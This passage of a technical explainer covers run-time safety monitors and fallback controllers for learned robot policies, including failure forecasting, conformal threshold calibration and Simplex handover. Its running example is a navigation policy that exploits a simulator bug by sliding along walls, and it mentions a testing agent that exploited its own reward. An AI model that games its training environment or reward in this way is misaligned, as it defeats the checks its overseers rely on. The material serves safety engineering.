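where α_traj is a tolerance set during calibration and r_T shrinks with the number of steps, T. With α = 0.1 and an adjustment rate of 0.05, r_T is 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for short runs. It also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs. A real corridor that blocks the robot does not resemble a simulator that lets it slide, so the calibration runs should come from the real robot. Even then, the guarantee limits prediction errors, not collisions.

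A latent state can also leave out information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state may share one latent state, and the filter then has to treat them alike. The navigation policy's laser readings can likewise be identical for a pinned robot and a sliding one. Designers can reduce the problem by including safety labels when they train the world model, or by adding a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

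### Forecasting failure from images and actions

Another approach trains a network to predict failure directly, without a safety value. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two such predictions. A detector estimates the current risk from features of the camera images. A predictor uses the same features and the policy's proposed actions to estimate what the features will be after the robot executes those actions, and the detector's final layer turns that estimate into a second risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk passes its threshold, so it can reject an action before the robot starts it.

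Both networks learn from successful and failed runs of the policy. Liu and colleagues label every moment of a successful run 0 and raise the label steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run, without marking when the failure began. They then set the thresholds using separate successful runs.

The main score is the average of two numbers: the share of successful runs without an alarm, and the share of failures caught, with each caught failure weighted by the fraction of the run still remaining, so that earlier alarms score higher. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or always raises one at the first step. For each test, the table compares ReAP with the best result from any other detector, including FIPER and SAFE. Balanced accuracy ignores timing.

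| Policy and test | ReAP, time-weighted | Best other | ReAP, balanced accuracy | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.701 | 0.622 | 0.770 | 0.808 |
| π0, simulated | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.701 | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Fast-WAM, simulated | 0.651 | 0.578 | 0.779 | 0.636 |
| π0.5, folding cloth | 0.603 | 0.624 | 0.713 | 0.688 |
| π0.5, stacking plates | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.900 | 0.893 |
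| π0.5, picking up cubes | 0.718 | 0.668 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

ReAP averages 0.708 on the time-weighted score in simulation and 0.713 on the real robot, with balanced accuracies of 0.800 and 0.804. Its advantage in simulation comes mostly from raising alarms earlier, since another detector had a higher balanced accuracy in three of the four tests. Each real task had only 40 test runs, so the small margins there are weak evidence.

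The predictor does use the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues replaced the action with one from another run of the same task, the predictor's time-weighted score for OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. The detector, which does not receive the action, scored 0.671, so prediction improved the score only slightly. However, the two networks often caught different failures. At one threshold setting, of the 75 OpenVLA failures, the predictor caught 17 that the detector missed, and the detector caught four that the predictor missed. Together they caught 62, but they also raised an alarm in 21 of the 75 successful runs. For π0, they caught 51 of 60 failures and flagged three of 90 successes.

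The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 takes to propose its actions on a data-centre graphics card. That is longer than the 10 milliseconds between commands on the robots in Rana and colleagues' 2021 work, but short enough for a check that runs once when a burst of disagreement begins. Liu and colleagues also describe a similar system, ContactGuard, which predicts the state after a grasp just before the gripper closes. A navigation robot could similarly run its prediction when it comes near a wall.

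None of these tests involved a simulator exploit, and Liu and colleagues trained and tested each monitor in the same environment. Like SAFE, ReAP would need examples of wall-sliding failing on a real robot, and it might need them for each kind of task. On three tasks left out of its training, ReAP's time-weighted score for OpenVLA was 0.568, not far above the 0.5 that a monitor would get by doing nothing. Liu and colleagues only recorded the real-robot alarms, so the tests do not show whether stopping the robot would have prevented the failures.

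### Monitoring written requirements

An engineer can also write down what the robot must do and have a program check it continuously, which requires no examples of failure. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a language for writing requirements on measurements that change over time. It combines thresholds with operators such as "always" and "eventually", which can have time limits. For example, a requirement might be that the robot always stays at least 0.05 metres from the nearest obstacle.

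The language gives a robustness score as well as a pass or fail. The score measures by how much a run meets or violates a requirement. For the distance requirement, it is the smallest recorded distance minus 0.05 metres, so a run with a smallest distance of 0.07 metres scores +0.02 and one with 0.03 metres scores −0.02. The monitor can therefore track a shrinking margin before any violation occurs.

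A second requirement could catch the stall that follows wall-sliding. Whenever the speed command is above 0.1, the robot must move at least 0.05 metres within the next second. A blocked robot that doesn't move under full forward command scores −0.05. The engineer doesn't have to know that the simulator allowed sliding or that the policy had learned an exploit. But the requirement would also flag a robot that commands slow forward motion while waiting for a person to pass, so someone has to decide whether to allow that exception.

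If the measurements are accurate, such a monitor can guarantee a correct verdict on the part of the run it has recorded. Verification before deployment aims for a much stronger guarantee, a proof that every possible run meets the requirement. Set-propagation tools are one of the main methods for such proofs, but Manganaris and colleagues note that these tools need accurate system models and have mostly worked on small simulated systems, such as simplified cars and quadrotors. Run-time monitoring scales to much more complex robots because it examines only the run in progress.

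Some monitors also forecast the next few seconds and apply the requirement to the forecast. This can give a warning before contact, but the guarantee then depends on the forecasting model. If that model lets the robot slide along walls, it will predict steady progress, and the movement requirement will appear to be met. The monitor would still raise an alarm for the distance requirement, because the predicted path touches the wall.

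## Setting the alarm and handing over control

To use a monitor's score, an engineer must choose the value at which the robot stops following the policy. This is difficult when the robot makes 100 decisions a second, because a monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of decisions does so about once every ten seconds. In 2020, Rana and colleagues measured 184 seconds for one of the fused controller's routes. At 100 decisions a second, a drive of that length would contain 18,400 decisions and about 18 false alarms. For 95% of such drives to finish without one, the false-alarm rate would have to be about three in a million decisions, assuming that the decisions were independent.

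A robot's situation hardly changes in a hundredth of a second, so consecutive decisions are not independent. False alarms therefore come in bursts, and the false-alarm rate per decision gives little idea of how often the robot will be interrupted. Recent detectors set their thresholds using whole runs instead.

### Calibrating on whole runs

The usual method is conformal prediction. The engineer lets the policy drive several times, keeps the M successful runs, records the highest score in each, and sorts these from lowest to highest. The threshold is number k in the list, where

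k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

Here δ is the target share of successful runs with a false alarm, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a target of 5%, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. Agia proves the false-alarm limit for STAC with this rule.

The rule works because a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Two of those places lie above the 49th smallest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the 48th smallest score would give 3/51, or 5.9%, which exceeds the target.

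With few successful runs, the alarm threshold may have to be the highest score among them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target for the false-alarm rate, so its threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% target needs at least 99. Agia had ten runs for the real chair-pushing task, so even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%.

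The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs that the engineer might have collected. With 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% whenever at most one of them falls among the highest-scoring 5% of all possible runs. The probability of that is

0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ = 0.28.

So more than a quarter of engineers who followed the procedure correctly would end up above their target, though only about 3% would be above 10%.

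The number of false alarms per shift also depends on run length. If each calibration run lasts two minutes, an eight-hour shift is equivalent to 240 runs, and a rate of 3.9% per run means about nine false alarms per shift. Someone who can tolerate only one a day needs a much lower target rate and several hundred calibration runs.

Some detectors let the threshold change during a run, because scores often start low. *SAFE* and the method of Xu and colleagues fit an upper limit that follows the typical scores over a successful run, and the false-alarm guarantee still covers the whole run. A simpler method takes a separate percentile at every time step, but it has no such guarantee, because each step adds to the chance of a false alarm. Römer and colleagues compared these options with a constant threshold in FIPER, averaging over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. The loose thresholds in the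 earlier results were separate percentiles, and the strict ones were fitted limits. The constant threshold raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs and caught 59% of failures, both the lowest of the three. All three exceeded the false-alarm targets, probably because the test runs included altered objects and layouts that were not in the calibration runs.

A constant threshold probably suits a navigation robot best. The robot's routes differ in length, so the time elapsed has little to do with the situation it is in.

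### What calibration leaves open

Conformal calibration assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are independent draws from the same conditions. Even when that assumption holds, calibration limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet any false-alarm target while missing every exploit. Agia notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would need data from failed runs, which these methods are designed to do without.

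Calibrating a threshold in the faulty simulator can hide the exploit, just as training a detector there can. Suppose two of the 50 successful runs include a slide along the wall with a scaled disagreement score, D², of 6.9, and no other run scores as high. The threshold, set at the 49th smallest of the runs' maximum scores, is then 6.9. The alarm sounds only above the threshold, so the same slide never triggers it.

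The calibration runs should therefore come from the real robot. Someone should also check the recordings for wall contact, because a robot can scrape along a wall and still reach the goal. Suitable runs may be scarce, since the policies that Rana and colleagues tested failed on every real route when they drove alone. Shorter routes, with a person ready to stop the robot, could supply the data, but the false-alarm limit would then apply only to similar short routes.

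A system with several alarms must divide its allowed false-alarm rate among them. If high uncertainty and predicted harm can each trigger the fallback, a 2.5% target for each keeps the total at or below 5%. With 50 runs, that target sets each threshold at the highest recorded score. FIPER doesn't need to divide the rate because it requires both of its signals to raise an alarm, which can't produce more false alarms than using either signal alone.

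### A rule for four situations

The monitor can combine uncertainty and disagreement by giving each its own threshold. The plain distance between the two mean actions is a good measure of disagreement here. D² would mix the two signals again because it shrinks as uncertainty grows.

| Policy's uncertainty | Disagreement | Likely situation | Controller that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Familiar state, similar commands | Learned policy |
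| High | Low | Unfamiliar state, similar commands | Prior controller |
| High | High | Unfamiliar state, conflicting commands | Prior controller |
| Low | High | Better action or exploit | Policy if a consequence check approves its action, otherwise the prior controller |

Handing control to the prior controller in the second row changes little, because its command is close to the policy's. The consequence check in the last row can be any of the predictions described earlier, such as a short simulation in which walls stop the robot. If the check is unavailable, too slow or inconclusive, the prior controller acts.

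The two thresholds need different settings. Crossing the uncertainty threshold takes control away from the policy, so the engineer should set it based on how often it causes false alarms. Crossing the disagreement threshold only starts a consequence check, so this threshold can be much lower, limited mainly by how many checks the robot's computer can run. If the robot has no consequence check, crossing the disagreement threshold triggers the fallback directly, so the engineer must consider false alarms there too.

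The last row assumes that the prior controller is also confident. If sensor noise makes that controller's commands vary widely, a large gap between them and the policy's commands is weak evidence against the policy. In that case, the robot could slow down until the readings improve.

The prior controller's action should go through the same check when there is time, because it can also lead to a collision. If both actions fail the check, a wheeled robot can brake. A walking robot may fall if it simply stops, so it needs a third behaviour, such as crouching.

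### Always falling back

Rana and colleagues' suggestion for total disagreement amounts to leaving out the check in the last row. It is easy to build and avoids averaging.

Whether it is a good trade depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a confident disagreement is harmful, C the cost of the harm and B the cost of giving up a good action. Falling back is cheaper on average when pC is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

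p > B/(B + C).

Suppose that rejecting a good action loses two seconds, while a collision loses ten minutes because a person has to free the robot. Falling back is then better whenever p, the probability that the policy's action causes a collision, is above 0.3%, even if most of the rejected actions would have been good. If the robot can instead back away from a light bump in eight seconds, the threshold rises to 20%. If the policy is right in 90% of confident disagreements, p is 10% in those cases, so always falling back is clearly sensible for the first robot but wastes time for the second. An engineer could estimate p by reviewing recorded disagreements.

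Always falling back to the prior controller also brings back its oscillation and its stalls at local minima. During a stall, the laser scan and the disagreement don't change, so the robot could stay stuck indefinitely.

A timer that returns control to the policy after a few seconds may not free a stalled robot. The policy drives forward a few centimetres, its disagreement with the prior controller triggers another fallback, and the potential field pulls the robot back. The monitor would have to leave the policy in control until the robot was well clear of the point where it stalled, while a consequence check for collisions kept running.

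### Handing over while recovery is possible

Handing control to the prior controller helps only if that controller can still keep the robot safe. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot in the earlier stopping example needs 8.75 centimetres to stop. If the alarm triggers 5 centimetres from a wall straight ahead, no controller can prevent a collision unless the robot can turn away in time.

Control engineers have long dealt with this problem using the Simplex architecture, which they developed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts for a path-following robot. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy with no guarantees, normally drives the robot. A high-assurance controller can stabilise the system but may be slower. A decision module switches to the high-assurance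 controller when the high-performance controller's actions may become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

The decision module needs to know the recoverable states, those from which the high-assurance controller can bring the system back to safety. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, worked these out for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. The state x consists of two angles and their speeds. They approximated the recoverable states by an ellipsoid,

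xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a matrix that they chose to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping it inside the recoverable region. The left side is an instability index, which is 0 at the upright position and reaches 1 at the edge. If only one angle mattered and the fallback could recover from 10 degrees, the index would be the square of the angle divided by 10.

The high-performance controller was a small neural network trained in simulation by an evolutionary algorithm. When a push drove the index past 1, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the rod back towards upright, and the network then resumed control. The switch doesn't depend on the network's outputs or on how uncertain it is. A policy that had learned an exploit would therefore lose control at the same boundary as an uncertain one, which makes Simplex attractive when the fault is unknown.

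This approach still relies on a correct model of the fallback controller. Nesti and colleagues tested states on the edge of their ellipsoid in simulation while varying the physical parameters by 5%, and the safe controller never failed. They point out that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee. It would also miss a structural fault in the simulator. If the simulated prior controller can slide along a wall to safety, states next to the wall will look recoverable when they are not.

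A bad command can also take the system out of the recoverable region in a single step, so the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. A wheeled robot at 0.25 metres per second moves only 2.5 millimetres between commands, so a small extra margin would be enough to replace the prediction.

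The monitor and the safe controller ran in a protected partition of the computer, separate from the one running the network. The monitor also switched to the safe controller if the network's command was late. The slowest complete cycle took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4 milliseconds allowed. A consequence check on a robot needs the same isolation and deadlines, because the policy must not stay in control if the check freezes.

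The group's second system, a four-wheeled rover with a laser scanner and a camera, is closer to the corridor example. It had to drive down a corridor past obstacles. Writing equations for everything that could go wrong was impractical, so the monitor used safety zones based on measured distances. Nesti and colleagues report that the fallback handled the network's unsafe behaviour on both systems, though they tested both in a laboratory rather than in regular service.

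If the recoverable region is too small, the monitor intervenes earlier than it needs to and makes less use of the policy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by building the region at runtime to suit the robot's current context and by choosing among several fallback controllers. The paper reports that the system stayed safe under injected faults and protected the robot from errors by a controller trained to imitate examples. For the navigation robot, a second fallback that only brakes and backs away could cover states in which the potential field stalls.

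Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement run-time assurance. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for using it to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. ASTM revised the standard in 2021, and there may be a later edition. The builder of a ground robot could borrow its structure but would have to justify the limits separately.

### Giving control back

With a single threshold, the robot may switch controllers many times a second. For example, the policy steers towards a wall and crosses the threshold, the prior controller turns the robot away for one or two steps, and the policy takes over again. This chattering keeps the robot close to danger and wears out the motors.

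Separate thresholds for handing over and returning control prevent rapid switching between controllers. The pendulum's safe controller took over at an index of 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from upright, the rod had to return to about a third of the distance at which the safe controller took over. A navigation robot could hand over control when a wall is 10 centimetres away and return it at 35 centimetres. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs at least a second to cover the difference, so it cannot switch back and forth within a few commands.

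The robot can still cycle between the two controllers, though more slowly, because a policy that has learned to steer toward the wall will do so again as soon as it regains control. After two or three such handovers in one corridor, the prior controller should keep control until the robot leaves that corridor.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how researchers at Google trained a four-legged robot directly on hardware. They defined a "safety trigger set" of states, such as a low body height or a steep tilt, in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover. A separate recovery policy took over in those states and returned control only if an approximate model of the robot predicted that the coming states would all be safe. The researchers adjusted the trigger set on the real robot by running random actions and checking that the recovery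 policy prevented falls.

The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow-footed gait without falling. For the energy-saving walk, the share of time under the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero. While learning to balance on two legs, the robot fell four times, and the recovery policy's share dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%. The recovery policy was a trained network working with a conventional controller, so unlike a hand-designed prior controller, it could in principle have learned an exploit of its own.

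Even a single switch can be abrupt, as in the corridor, where the turn command jumps from −0.6 to +0.6 within a hundredth of a second. Limiting the change to 0.1 per command spreads the switch over 12 commands, or 0.12 seconds, during which the robot travels up to 3 centimetres. The monitor has to add that distance to its safety margin. This gradual switch also passes briefly through a turn of zero, the unsafe average in the earlier example of a pillar straight ahead.

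### Policies that depend on the safety filter

A filter or fallback that runs during training can change what the policy learns. If it always prevents crashes, the policy is less likely to learn to avoid them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies to measure this effect in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They varied the type of filter, whether the policy lost reward when the filter intervened, and the learning algorithm. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested each finished policy with the filter on and off.

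The table shows the average success rates of policies trained with PPO and a Simplex filter. The filter simulated taking the proposed action and then switching to the backup controller, and intervened if any predicted state was unsafe.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
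| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The spacecraft has to arrive slowly to dock, and the filter enforces a speed limit that tightens near the target. A policy that never learned to brake could do well until someone removed the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies "sometimes" become dependent. Policies trained the same way from different random starts differed, so testing only one could easily miss the problem.

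Penalising interventions made policies less likely to depend on the filter but did not rule this out. Among the filters, Simplex filters with a safe region defined in advance worked best for training policies that could later operate without one. The most consistent method used no filter in training and penalised safety violations instead. This is possible in a simulator but not always on hardware.

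Dependence on a safety shield is acceptable as long as the shield is always present. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy backed by a run-time assurance shield learns both what command to send and how long to wait before the next one. Policies trained with the shield needed fewer commands per episode than those trained without it, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. They could wait longer because the shield also provided a minimum level of safety at deployment.

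The number of interventions is a useful warning. In the same study's pendulum task with a fixed waiting time, the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps, so a conventional controller was in control most of the time. For the navigation robot, an engineer should compare the policy's simulated scores with the monitor on and off before installation. If the policy relies on the monitor, it will keep steering towards walls, and each missed alarm becomes more dangerous.

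### A test with a planted fault

Detection rates for ordinary failures don't show whether a monitor would catch an exploit. A direct test would create an exploit deliberately. The experimenter would train one policy in a simulator that lets the robot slide along walls, and a second policy in a copy that stops the robot on contact. Everything else would be the same, including the reward, arenas, motor noise and random starts.

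The experimenter first has to confirm the exploit by running the first policy with sliding on and off. If its score hardly drops without sliding, the policy has not learned to rely on the fault. Ten pairs of policies would be better than one, because separate training runs may produce different habits. Each policy needs its own ensemble, trained under the same collision rule. Otherwise the ensemble might disagree about sliding only because some members were trained where sliding was impossible.

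The policies then drive where sliding is impossible, first in the corrected simulator and later on a real robot, at low speed and with padded walls. The engineer calibrates the monitor on successful runs from the same setting and keeps those runs out of the test. In the first round, the monitor records alarms but does not interrupt the runs.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection | An alarm after the policy begins its approach to the wall and before contact |
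| Late detection | The first alarm comes after contact |
| Warning time | Time of contact minus time of alarm |
| False alarm | Any alarm during a successful run by the twin |
| Lost improvement | Extra time the twin needs when the monitor can take over |

Alarms can be counted as they were in the surgical-robot study, which had 320 failed and 80 successful runs. For most of the failures, three people marked when the failure began. An alarm counted as a detection only if the score was above the threshold at or after that moment, and any alarm in a successful run counted as false. For wall-sliding, the marked moment has to be the start of the approach, because an alarm after contact is too late to prevent the collision.

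Experimenters should report warning times together with detections and false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can have a low average detection time by flagging every run immediately or by flagging hardly any. In the earlier stopping example, the robot had to start reacting 0.35 seconds before contact, so a shorter warning would count as a failure.

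The number of runs limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If the monitor detects the exploit in 20 runs out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 out of 100, the upper limit is 3%. These figures apply to repeated runs of one policy, not to other policies or faults.

The routes must give the policy a chance to use the exploit. The real routes in the study by Kadian and colleagues probably did so too rarely. An automated search can find harder starting positions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to create critical situations for a mobile robot's collision avoidance. The agent worked as a testing tool, but its test conditions could lack variety, and it sometimes exploited its own reward instead of producing the intended tests. A person should review the situations the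 search finds.

The twin also needs difficult situations, especially ones where the learned policy is right to disagree with the prior controller. Local minima and narrow corridors would test whether the monitor can distinguish a better action from an exploit. Without them, a monitor that flagged every disagreement might look excellent.

In a second round, an alarm switches control to the prior controller, which shows whether that controller can prevent the collision and how much speed the twin loses. The experimenter should then repeat the test with other faults, such as a reward for the wrong behaviour or a far wall that always marks the goal. Whoever sets the thresholds should not know which fault comes next, since a monitor tuned to catch wall-sliding may catch nothing else.

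Published studies cover parts of this test. Kadian and colleagues compared policies trained with and without a real simulator fault but did not test a monitor. Pan and colleagues planted faulty rewards and tested detectors, but the detectors were applied to whole policies only after simulated runs had finished. The surgical study measured the timing of alarms relative to marked failures, but those failures did not come from learned exploits. It is unclear whether anyone has published the full comparison, with matched twins, a planted fault and a monitor that has to act before contact.
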